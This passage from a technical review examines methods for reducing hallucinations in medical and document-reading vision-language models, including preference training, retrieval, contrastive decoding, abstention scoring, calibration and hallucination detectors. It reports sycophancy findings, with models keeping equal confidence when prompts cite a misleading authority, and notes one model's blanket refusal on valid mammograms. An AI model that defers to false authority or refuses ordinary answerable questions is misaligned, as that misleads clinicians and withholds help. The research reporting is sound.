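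FIRE-MPO, proposed by Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, tries to remove the clue in the style. It takes the model's own answer and edits only the medical error, so the two versions might be identical except for "left" and "right". Only the words that differ count towards the reward. A penalty keeps the model's other word choices close to the original. Without it, the GREEN score for reports dropped by 22 points.

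Each pair also comes with a copy of the image in which noise covers the relevant area, and training reverses the preference for that copy. This has the same advantage as symmetric pairs, because favouring "left" in general helps with one image and hurts with the other. However, the loss does not reward the model for holding back when the evidence is gone, which is the paper's stated aim. If the finding is on the left and noise hides it, the loss rewards the model for preferring "right", which is false. It would be better to prefer an answer such as "the image does not show this clearly" for the noisy copy.

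HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B had a GREEN score of 80.7 after training with FIRE-MPO, compared with 71.7 after DPO and 71.6 before training. An earlier method that rewards only the differing words and has no image comparison reached 78.8, so most of the gain seems to come from more precise text pairs. On yes/no questions in VQA-RAD, FIRE-MPO scored 71.3% and DPO 71.7%.

### When damage removes the finding and when it doesn't

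The image comparison works only if the damage destroys the evidence for the answer. Suppose a program crops an X-ray to half its width and half its height, at a random position. If a small finding is a fraction d of the width from the nearest side, it falls within the crop's horizontal range with probability 2d. The same rule applies vertically. A nodule in the exact centre always stays in the crop. An effusion 20% of the way in from the side and 25% up from the bottom stays in with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

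If the finding is still visible after cropping, the better answer is still correct, but the loss pushes its probability below what it is for the full image, so the model learns to discount good evidence. Liu and colleagues found that crops and black images worked less well than noisy or similar photographs, and suggest that a crop may remove the part of the image needed to answer the question. mDPO's term is meant to have that effect, but it is a problem for symmetric pairs, because the cropped image needs a correct answer of its own.

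The effect of blur depends on the size of the finding. The same blur can erase the thin line at the edge of a small pneumothorax and leave a large effusion obvious. The MedVIGIL results showed that models also differ in how much blur they can handle, so a blur that makes a finding unreadable for one model may leave it readable for another.

Aiming the noise at the diseased area helped little in Zhu and colleagues' own comparison, although it should solve this problem. Noise on the marked area gave an average score of 59.9 on SLAKE, against 58.9 for noise over the whole image, and the difference on VQA-RAD was under 0.1. Perhaps the tool often marks the wrong area. A correct negative such as "no pneumothorax" also has no diseased area to cover. Unlike pairs of real images, artificially damaged images offer a shortcut, since a model could learn to recognise the damage and lower the probability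 of its answer whenever it finds some.

### Training on questions with false premises

Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallTune*, use ordinary fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. GPT-4o wrote more than a million questions and answers about 100,000 medical images. Roughly half of the questions contain a trap, such as a mass that does not exist, a wrong description of a real structure or a false medical claim. The answers to these questions correct the error. The other half are ordinary questions, included so that the model does not learn to say no to everything. Training on both halves worked better than training on either alone.

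For quality control, GPT-4o compared each item with the image's written annotations, without seeing the image, and rejected 7.3%. This catches contradictions with the annotations, but if the annotations omit a visible mass, a model trained on the dataset may learn to deny that the mass is there.

GPT-4o also scored the answers from 1 to 10. LLaVA-Med's score for clinical accuracy rose from 5.03 to 5.91 on trap questions and from 6.27 to 6.67 on ordinary ones. InternVL-1.5's rose from 4.24 to 4.99 on trap questions. InternVL-1.5's scores on ordinary questions are identical before and after training on all six measures. This looks like a copying error, so we can't tell from them whether training made its answers to ordinary questions worse. Because GPT-4o wrote the questions, checked them and judged the answers, results on other tests are more useful. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 32.4% to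 39.2% on PMC-VQA and from 49.8% to 52.3% on OmniMedVQA, without further training.

### From everyday photographs to professional images

A model trained on everyday photographs might also hallucinate less on X-rays, or a method developed on photographs might work when someone repeats the training with medical preference pairs. The studies of SymMPO, CHAIR-DPO, UE-DPO and C²-DPO do not test whether training on photographs reduces hallucination on medical scans, contracts or company accounts. Their closest test is TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. After C²-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B's TextVQA score was unchanged at 58.2%, and Qwen2-VL-2B's rose from 78.2% to 78.4%.

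The evidence on the second kind is better, but mixed. Zhu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-Med with three methods designed for photographs, and its accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions rose from 61.3% to between 69.1% and 70.5%. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine preference methods on two medical models. The table shows two of those methods next to ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns give the percentage of statements in the reference text that the model contradicted.

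| Model and training | Questions answered correctly | Contradicted, image captions | Contradicted, X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, untrained | 38.7 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 41.0 | 20.4 | 13.6 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| MMedPO | 40.1 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, untrained | 49.1 | 29.6 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.9 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| mDPO | 50.9 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| MMedPO | 51.8 | 26.9 | 22.8 |

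All nine methods improved accuracy on questions, but fine-tuning usually improved it about as much. Neither mDPO nor MMedPO beat fine-tuning on both models. MMedPO greatly reduced contradictions in LLaVA-Med's captions, but the share of reference statements that the model's X-ray reports covered fell from 15.8% to 10.8%. This result is much weaker than the one in the original MMedPO paper, perhaps because Kim and colleagues drew their training examples from the models' general training material. The comparison in the FIRE-MPO paper has no fine-tuned baseline, so fine-tuning alone might produce part of that method's gain.

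Experts then examined some of the outputs and found that LLaVA-Med misread the image in 90% of its captions before preference training. One DPO version cut severe misreadings to 50% of captions, but minor ones rose from 7.5% to about 30%, so roughly four captions in five still contained a misreading.

Kim and colleagues got better results by building pairs around the errors that the experts had found. They changed a key term in the answer, such as a location, and retrieved a real image to match the changed answer. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions rose by 6.9 points, 3.6 more than with the best of the nine existing methods. Its accuracy was then about 45.6%, still well below the 58.1% of GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025. A hospital that can use a stronger model may gain more by switching to it than by retraining a weak one.

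Contracts and accounts are better suited to such pairs than X-rays are, because software can change one fact in them and the right answer will still be known. It could produce two copies of the example lease, with rents of £2,400 and £2,900, and make both look like old scans. Each rent would be the better answer for its own copy and the worse one for the other. A third copy could have a smudge over the second digit, with "illegible" as the better answer. The same approach would work for a bar chart redrawn from altered figures. Among the document studies, the nearest equivalent is He and colleagues' training on damaged receipts and identity cards. It rewards the model for leaving unreadable characters blank, but compares groups of sampled answers instead of fixed pairs.

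## Reducing errors without retraining

Few hospitals or law firms can retrain the models they use, and companies that sell access to closed models rarely let customers change the weights. Customers can still change the prompt, give the model reference material, or check each answer with further requests. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can also change how the model chooses each word.

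### Prompts

A prompt is easy to change, but the same wording can help in one situation and hurt in another. Prompting GPT-5.1 to separate visual evidence from textual claims greatly raised its accuracy on pictures with false text. Telling a model to rely on the visual evidence can improve accuracy when there is an image, but it increased mirages when Asadi and colleagues supplied none. An office that adopts a new prompt should therefore test it with missing and wrong images as well as good ones.

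### Retrieval

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents or facts and adds what it finds to the model's input. Retrieval should help more when the model lacks knowledge than when it misreads an image.

Wu, Ai and Wu (2026), in *HalluciGuard-eye*, built a retrieval system for images of the retina. Its reference material is a knowledge graph, a network of 156,294 facts that link medical terms, such as a disease and its treatment. The model drafts five reports. For each draft, the system looks up the medical terms in the graph, follows links up to two steps further, and calculates

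$$\text{score} = \log P + 0.3\,a + 0.4\,g$$

where P is the probability the model gives the draft, a measures how well the draft matches the image, and g measures how closely its claims match the retrieved facts. The system keeps the draft with the highest score.

On 3,512 retinal photographs, 22.2% of HalluciGuard-Eye's reports contained a hallucination, compared with 38.4% for LLaVA-Med and 25.6% for MedRAG, which also uses a knowledge graph. Without its graph, HalluciGuard-Eye's rate was 29.8%. Looking up the facts added only 0.12 to 0.15 seconds per report.

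These rates probably understate how often the system hallucinates. A claim counted as a hallucination only if it matched neither the image nor the graph, so an invented lesion could pass if it was medically plausible. The system also chooses its drafts by the same two kinds of match. Ratings by five ophthalmologists are better evidence. On a five-point accuracy scale, they gave HalluciGuard-Eye 4.26, MedRAG 3.72 and LLaVA-Med 2.84. In a separate group of 512 patients, 8.5% of HalluciGuard-Eye's responses still contained a hallucination serious enough to delay a referral or prompt needless urgent treatment, compared with 14.4% for MedRAG.

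Adding a graph to an existing model without retraining it would probably reduce errors less than Wu and colleagues did, because they also trained their model in three stages, which took 108 hours on eight processors. Leaving out the second stage raised the hallucination rate to 28.9%, almost as much as removing the graph did.

An incomplete graph can also do harm. When the researchers hid all facts about rare or recently introduced terms, the rate rose to 32.1%, higher than with no graph. Retrieving more facts did not always help. Following links for four steps instead of two found more of the important evidence but also more irrelevant facts, and the rate rose from 22.2% to 23.6%.

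The accuracy of other retrieval methods varies widely. *Med-VCD* (Mahdavi, Khodakaramimaghsoud et al., 2025) compared three of them on LLaVA-Med-1.5, which without retrieval answered about 75% of yes/no questions correctly on each of two chest X-ray datasets. RULE raised accuracy to 88% on one dataset and 84% on the other. MedDr reached 83% on the first but only 55% on the second, 21 points below the model alone.

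### Checking the answer with further requests

A second pass can check a finished answer against the image. *Mitigating multimodal hallucinations through visual attention tracing and origin-point regeneration* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Woodpecker, a method that splits an answer into individual claims. It checks each claim with an object detector and a model that answers questions about images, then rewrites the unsupported parts. This takes several model calls, and a mistake by the detector can introduce a new error.

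*MARCUS* (AshleyLab, 2026), from the same Stanford group as the *Mirage* study, describes a system that checks whether its answers depend on the image. The system has separate small models for electrocardiograms (ECGs, which trace the heart's electrical activity), ultrasound and MRI. A controlling program rephrases each question three times and sends each version to the relevant model. It also sends the question without the image. The confidence score rises when the rephrased questions get the same answer, and when that answer differs from the one given without the image. If the score is low, the system declines to answer or adds a warning.

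The individual models had mirage rates similar to those of the leading general models, which AshleyLab puts at about 38% for GPT-5 and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asadi and colleagues report that the check reduced the whole system's rate to zero while preserving diagnostic accuracy. AshleyLab also reports that MARCUS correctly answered 70% of questions about combined heart tests, compared with 22% and 27% for the two general models. The check is unlikely to explain that lead, because the group trained its models on more than 13 million heart images and signals from Stanford.

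A mirage rate of zero is less impressive if the researchers measured it by supplying no image, as in the group's earlier tests. The requests "with" and "without" the image would then be identical, so the answers should match and the system should flag them. Software that checks whether a file is attached would catch this failure with less computation.

Comparing a model's answer with the one it gives without the image is more useful when an image was supplied, but it can suppress correct answers. Suppose that 95 of 100 X-rays show no pneumothorax, and that the model says "no pneumothorax" when it has no image. A strict check would flag all 95 correct negative answers, because each matches the answer given without the image. Before buying such a system, a hospital should ask how many correct answers it withholds.

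The check seems better suited to scanned documents. A model could hardly guess the example lease's rent of £2,400 without the scan, so getting the same answer with and without it would be a strong warning. The warning would be much weaker if a covering email also gave the rent.

Each question needs at least four model calls instead of one. The calls can run at the same time, so they mainly add computation rather than delay.

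A model can also respond to the presence of an image without using the information in it that is specific to the patient. *ECG Mirage* (September 2026) tested this by asking four open models to predict outcomes from a patient's health record and ECG. The ECG made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 52.3% with the right ECG, 52.5% with another patient's and 53.4% with none. MedGemma did better with the right ECG than with none, but no better than with another patient's. A check that only removes the image could therefore miss MedGemma's failure. Adding a request with another patient's image would help to detect it, but would require one more call.

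### Contrastive decoding

Changing how a model chooses its words requires the raw score it gives each possible next word, which closed models usually do not provide in full. Contrastive decoding compares these scores for the real image v and a distorted copy v′. With x for the question and the answer so far, the new score for a word y is

$$s_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,s(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,s(y \mid v', x)$$

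where α sets the strength of the correction. The idea is that a word which scores well even with a distorted image probably owes its score to the language prior.

If a model is choosing between two answers about an X-ray and α is 1, the method doubles each answer's score with the real image and subtracts that answer's score with the distorted image.

| Answer | Real image | Distorted image | New score |
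|---|---|---|---|
| "Effusion" | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 |
| "No effusion" | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8 |

The model would have answered "effusion", but now answers "no effusion". If these are the only two options, the probability of "effusion" falls from 55% to 27%.

The real image lowered the score for "effusion" by 0.2 and raised the score for "no effusion" by 1.0. Contrastive decoding doubled both changes. If the distorted image carries no useful information, the method strengthens whatever the real image contributed and leaves the text's contribution unchanged.

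The method strengthens misreadings in the same way. Suppose the patient does have a small effusion, which the referral note mentions but the encoder barely registers. The scores could be the same as those in the table, and the correction would turn a right answer into a missed finding. Noise over the lungs in the distorted image might also look like fluid and raise the score for "effusion", which the method would then subtract from the correct answer's score.

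The new score can also favor a very unlikely word. A word that scores −1.0 with the real image and −6.0 with the distorted one gets a new score of 4.0, higher than both sensible answers. Developers therefore usually restrict the choice to words that are reasonably likely with the real image.

### Which methods failed on medical images

*MEDHEVAL* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of changing a model's decoding or attention, none developed specifically for medicine. Its 15,976 medical questions separate errors by cause: misreading the image, lacking medical knowledge, and failing to consider the patient's history.

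VCD is the contrastive method described above. DoLa compares the model's later layers with its earlier ones, and M3ID favours words that depend more on the image. PAI increases attention to the image. AVISC and DAMRO correct for parts of the image that attract too much attention. OPERA penalises answers when attention concentrates on a few earlier words, and goes back to rewrite the answer if the pattern continues.

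The table gives results for LLaVA-Med-1.5. The first three columns are percentages. The last is a score from 0 to 5 for hallucination in answers about medical knowledge, where lower is better.

| Method | X-ray questions answered correctly | False findings among those reported | Reference findings reported | Knowledge hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 19.7 | 13.3 | 1.76 |
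| VCD | 67.2 | 21.1 | 14.0 | 1.79 |
| DoLa | 71.4 | 23.9 | 6.3 | 1.63 |
| OPERA | 74.2 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 1.58 |
| AVISC | 66.5 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 1.82 |
| M3ID | 66.7 | 18.2 | 10.7 | 2.11 |
| DAMRO | 65.4 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 1.76 |
| PAI | 73.1 | 24.1 | 7.8 | 1.61 |

OPERA, PAI and DoLa reduced visual errors on the closed questions, while the other four methods slightly increased them. But the improvement on questions did not extend to reports. With DoLa, the model included fewer than half as many of the radiologists' findings as before, and a larger share of the findings it reported were false. M3ID lowered the share of false findings by 1.6 percentage points but also reduced the number of correct findings by about a fifth. With only 490 reports, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

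A single quality score could hide these losses. PAI raised the RadGraph score for the same reports from 5.0 to 9.1, although the share of reference findings reported fell from 13.3% to 7.8%.

The effects also differed between closely related models, so a hospital can't assume that a setting that worked on one version of a model will work on the next. On the original LLaVA-Med, DoLa raised the share of reference findings that the model reported from 25.2% to 29.0%. OPERA raised it to 27.6% and cut false findings from 20.9% to 16.4%.

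Missing knowledge was harder to correct. A method that changes how a model uses an image cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Only OPERA consistently improved accuracy on closed questions about medical knowledge. In free-text answers, DoLa and PAI reduced hallucination slightly in both models, while OPERA reduced it in only one.

The methods did worst when the answer depended on the patient's history. All seven lowered LLaVA-Med's accuracy on these questions. Only OPERA, PAI and DoLa improved LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy, and only slightly. Contrastive decoding gives more weight to the image but not to the history, which would explain its failure on these questions. PAI may fail for a similar reason, since it also favours the image over the text.

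Choosing a different model made more difference than any of these methods. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, answered 79.4% of the X-ray questions correctly without modification. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, reported 33.9% of the reference findings, and 6.9% of the findings in its reports were false. None of the seven methods brought either LLaVA-Med model close to CheXagent on both measures at once.

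### Med-VCD

Mahdavi and colleagues adapted contrastive decoding to medical images in a method called Med-VCD. It gets its second set of scores by hiding half of the image vectors at random and passing the rest straight to the model's output layer. While the model writes, Med-VCD also discards the vectors least relevant to the image, about a fifth of the total. It reduces attention to a few vectors that attract too much of it. The correction is fairly weak, with α at 0.3.

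On five medical datasets, Med-VCD raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's average accuracy from 67.3% to 80.2%. Ordinary contrastive decoding lowered the average to 64.5% and reduced accuracy on four of the five datasets. But Med-VCD also uses beam search, a standard technique that follows several possible answers at once and keeps the most probable. Beam search alone raised the average to 71.8%, so it may account for about a third of Med-VCD's gain.

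Med-VCD also reduced false statements without suppressing correct ones. In LLaVA-Med's chest X-ray reports, the share of false findings fell from 20.9% to 15.0%, while the share of reference findings that the reports included rose from 25.2% to 32.7%. Without the contrastive step, the share of false findings was 17.9%, so about half of the reduction depended on that step.

Making the correction too strong cancelled part of the benefit. With α at 1.0, false findings rose to 16.0%, and the RadGraph score was 7.7, slightly below the 7.9 without contrast. Mahdavi and colleagues chose the best value of α on the same reports they used to measure the gain, so the gain will probably be somewhat smaller on a hospital's own images.

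The comparison with rival methods is also uncertain. The paper's scores for the seven other methods match those of Chang and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that Mahdavi and colleagues copied the scores instead of rerunning the methods. If so, part of Med-VCD's lead could come from different settings.

According to the abstract, Med-VCD avoids the extra time of a second decoding pass, but the paper's measurements do not support this. The table shows how long LLaVA-Med took to answer the chest X-ray questions with each method.

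| Method | Time (seconds) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 494 | 69.8 |
| VCD | 904 | 69.7 |
| Med-VCD | 936 | 75.7 |
| DoLa | 974 | 72.3 |
| PAI | 1,974 | 72.6 |
| OPERA | 2,643 | 73.2 |

Med-VCD almost doubled the answering time and was slightly slower than ordinary contrastive decoding. Even OPERA's delay is small for a single question, at about 0.4 seconds if the test covered all 5,587 questions. The delay would be longer for a full report, and a hospital that processes thousands of scans a day would need several times as much computing power.

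### Rewriting from where attention was lost

Contrastive methods adjust every word, including words that were already right. Li and colleagues instead look for the point where an answer starts to go wrong. Their method measures how much attention the model gives to the image as it writes each word. If attention drops suddenly, the method keeps the correct text before the drop, deletes the rest, and has the model rewrite the deleted part with more attention to the image.

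In tests, the method placed the start of a hallucination at or before the first false word in 84.1% of cases and missed the other 15.9%. It found the exact word in 41.8% of cases, but in roughly another 42% it cut too early and discarded some correct text. Each cut also adds time, because the model has to write the rest of the answer again.

With this method, LLaVA-1.5, a general model from 2023, still mentioned an object that was not there in 40.2% of its descriptions of everyday photographs, compared with 44.6% with OPERA. The other three models tested were of similar age, and the results do not show how well the method works on X-rays or documents.

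Low attention to the image is an imperfect sign of error. A model can complete a stock phrase such as "pleural effusion" with little information from the image, so attention may drop even when the word is correct. The opposite problem is more serious for scanned documents, where a model can attend closely to the right place in a lease and still read a 4 as a 9. A method that checks for low attention would miss this error and leave the wrong rent in the answer.

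## Deciding when the model should decline and a person take over

Correction methods don't remove every wrong rent or invented finding, so an organisation still has to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person. The decision depends on how likely an answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The scoring rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average p − c(1 − p), which is positive when

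$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. If the harm is three times the benefit, the chance has to exceed 75%, and if it is nineteen times the benefit, 95%. Many tests don't deduct points for wrong answers, so guessing can only help the score.

In an office, declining also has a cost, because a person then has to do the work. Let r be the cost of checking an answer and L the loss from a wrong one. A check that catches every error pays for itself when

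$$(1-p)\,L > r$$

One misread digit in the example lease's rent put the five-year total out by £30,000. If checking the rent takes £5 of someone's time, the check is worth making when the chance of an error is above 1 in 6,000, and every error rate in the document tests was far higher than that. If a wrong phone number costs £20 to correct, a £5 check is worth making only when the chance of an error is above 25%. A single confidence cut-off for the whole lease would therefore be too lax for the rent or too strict for the phone number.

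### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, is a test of difficult diagnoses from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Version 1, from September 2025, had 50 cases and counted correct diagnoses. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API with more reasoning.

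Gemini 3 Pro's lead over trainees, 51% to 45%, amounts to three of the 50 cases, and scores on the three longer runs ranged from 26 to 30 points out of 50. The model may or may not be better than a trainee on such cases. Its lead over GPT-5 is more than ten cases, which is much less likely to be due to luck.

Version 2.0, from July 2026, has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

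Models with different accuracy can reach the same score of 758, so Claude's score does not mean it diagnosed 38% of the cases. If each case is worth up to 10 points, a model that always answered with full confidence would need to get about 69% right, while a model that declined every case it would have got wrong would need only 38%. The table compares two invented models that use full confidence whenever they answer.

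| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score, equal penalty | Score, triple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 | −1,200 |
| Model B | 90 | 20 | 90 | 45% | 700 | 300 |

Model A makes more correct diagnoses, but model B has the higher score because it makes far fewer wrong ones. Among the real models, too, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 ranked first when the score also accounted for confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a separate index of how well a model handles cases alone and passes uncertain ones to a specialist. Open and medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

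The scoring has a weakness if, at the lower confidence levels too, a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses. With k points at stake and a probability p of being right, the average gain is k(2p − 1), so a model that is 60% sure does best by claiming full confidence. The score then rewards declining below 50%, but not reporting 60% confidence honestly. Unequal stakes would fix this. If a low-confidence answer gained or lost 1 point, while a high-confidence answer gained 2 or lost 4, claiming high confidence would give the higher average score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

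### Declining because there is nothing to read

A missing image should be the easiest case for declining. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models questions about mammograms and added the option "None of the above". They then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or left it out. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose "None of the above". BI-RADS is the standard code for what a mammogram shows and what should happen next.

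| Model | BI-RADS, real image | BI-RADS, no valid image | Breast density, real image | Breast density, no valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.7 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8 | 91.7 | 33.2 | 81.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 75.3 |

Much of Qwen2-VL's apparent caution without a valid image was blanket refusal, since it also rejected every option for most of the real mammograms on the BI-RADS question. InternVL3's answers changed far more when it had no valid image.

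InternVL3 was still poor at recognising when a real mammogram was too hard for it to read correctly, which seems to be a different skill from detecting a missing image. Among responses with a readable explanation, it chose the right BI-RADS category 7.9% of the time, while always choosing the most common category would have scored 59.4%.

"None of the above" is also an awkward way to decline, because choosing it means saying that every listed category is wrong. A patient whose mammogram failed to upload still belongs in one of them. The test would have been fairer with an option such as "I cannot tell from this image".

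### Stated confidence and calibration

Nam and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in each option from 0 to 100. The models rated their chosen answer at about 90 to 100 whether or not they had a valid mammogram. MedGemma's confidence averaged about 95 when it assigned a BI-RADS category even though the image was blank, unrelated or missing.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. To measure it, testers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

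$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total number of answers. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the error is 30 percentage points.

To help decide which answers a person should check, a model's confidence scores must be well calibrated and also lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give a reviewer no reason to check one answer before another.

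That difference in confidence can disappear when a prompt attributes a misleading claim to an authority. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (October 2026) reports that, given such prompts, models stated about the same confidence for right and wrong answers. According to UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026), Handler, Bedi and Shah found in a May 2026 preprint that five advanced language models often answered medical questions before they had enough information. Safety prompts made this less common but did not stop it.

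### Asking again and measuring disagreement

Instead of asking a model how sure it is, a tester can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures the disagreement in meaning, so that "fluid around the left lung" and "left pleural effusion" count as the same answer. A language model puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. With p_i for the share of answers in group i,

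$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose ten answers about an X-ray fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, for an effusion, a collapsed lung and a normal chest:

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80$$

Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. A system can decline whenever the entropy is above a chosen limit.

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tried this on 706 questions about radiology images. GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025) answered each question 15 times. The researchers used base-10 logarithms, which turn the 0.80 above into 0.35, just over their stricter limit of 0.3.

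| | GPT-4o, questions kept | GPT-4o, correct (%) | GPT-4.1, questions kept | GPT-4.1, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 706 | 51.7 | 706 | 54.8 |
| Entropy up to 0.6 | 499 | 62.9 | 626 | 60.4 |
| Entropy up to 0.3 | 334 | 76.3 | 499 | 63.8 |

With the stricter limit, the filter kept about 255 of GPT-4o's right answers and 79 of its wrong ones, and discarded about 110 right answers. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, the kept answers would score only 255 − 237 = 18 points. GPT-4.1's kept answers would score −225 points.

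Much of the improvement came from dropping questions about abnormalities. These made up a quarter of the questions in the larger of the two datasets, and the rest covered easier matters such as the type of scan or the organ shown. GPT-4o got only 13.6% of the abnormality questions right, and the strict filter kept just 11 of the 125. If accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same and only the mix had changed, GPT-4o's accuracy on this dataset would still have risen from 59.0% to 72.6%. It actually rose to 79.0%, so the change of mix accounts for about two-thirds of the gain for GPT-4o, and nearly nine-tenths for GPT-4.1. A hospital could get most of this benefit by not asking these models about abnormalities, but those are the questions radiologists most want answered.

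The method costs about 72 cents per question at the price the researchers assumed for GPT-4o, mostly for the 210 comparisons between answers. The comparisons can run at the same time, so the delay only doubles, from about three seconds to six.

### When the model repeats the same mistake

Semantic entropy measures consistency, so it misses a false answer that the model gives every time. GPT-4o wrongly called one scan a "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero. On abnormalities, the strict filter kept 31 of GPT-4.1's 125 answers, and only three of those were right, a lower share than before filtering.

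*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods for detecting false answers to the endoscopy questions that Khanal and colleagues had compiled. The table gives the AUC for four of these methods (0.5 is chance).

| Method | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | MedGemma-27B | Lingshu-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
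| Semantic entropy | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between repeated answers) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Highest uncertainty about any one word | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| ReXTrust (classifier on internal vectors) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy was close to useless here, and for MedGemma-4B it was worse than chance, because wrong answers tended to be more consistent than right ones. Lawal and colleagues attribute this to what they call confident confabulation. In their example, Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" eight times out of ten for an image of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, though many doctors would call that answer imprecise rather than false.

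Confidently repeated mistakes also cannot be the whole explanation, because only 8.9% of the false answers had agreement of 80% or more across samples (20.4% for Lingshu-32B). Right answers may have varied a lot too, which would make consistency a poor guide even where the model was not repeating a mistake.

ReXTrust's lead should be discounted somewhat. Lawal and colleagues trained it on up to 2,400 answers from the same dataset, with the same 12 questions per image, while the other methods had no such training. It could have learned which of the 12 questions a model usually gets wrong. GREEN, the judge whose counts of false findings often differed from radiologists', supplied the labels for both training and testing. ReXTrust also needs the model's internal vectors, so customers of GPT, Claude or Gemini cannot use it with those models.

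### What internal signals pick up

To look for shortcuts of this kind, Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton tested seven detectors on captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 everyday photographs (*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, October 2026). They compared the detectors with a rule that uses neither the picture nor the meaning of the words, and rates an object as more suspicious the later it appears in the caption.

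That rule had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the best detector. Models tend to name large, obvious objects first and small or doubtful ones later, so how late an object appears in an ordinary caption predicts fairly well whether it is an error.

Some hallucination detectors apparently relied on little more than how late a word appears in the caption. One method adds up the attention from a word to the image, and another adds up its attention to the earlier words of the caption. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, both worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank image but kept the caption. Both fell nearly to chance when the researchers asked the same model to describe the smallest objects first. Radiology reports often cover the organs in a fixed order, so a detector like this might just flag whatever comes last in the template.

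For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that combined all seven detectors with word position reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone. Even the simple measures based on word probabilities improved the classifier, probably because they respond to errors that the attention measures miss. A hospital that tests such a detector on its own reports should include the position rule as a baseline and repeat the test with blank images.

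### Buying a guarantee with labelled cases

A hospital might want to accept some answers without review, provided no more than 20% of those are wrong. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how many answers such a guarantee would cover. They used five open general models, nine measures of confidence and three sets of medical image questions.

The hospital labels a sample of its own questions and tries 100 confidence cut-offs. For each cut-off, it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate among the accepted answers. It then keeps the most permissive cut-off whose upper limit is within the tolerance. With 95% probability, the error rate will stay within the tolerance on future questions of the same kind.

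The upper limit makes strict tolerances expensive. Even if n accepted answers contain no errors, an exact binomial calculation certifies a tolerance τ only when

$$(1-\tau)^n \le \frac{0.05}{100}$$

where dividing by 100 allows for the number of cut-offs tried. A 20% tolerance needs 35 flawless answers and a 5% tolerance needs 149. Real models make mistakes among their most confident answers, so they need many more.

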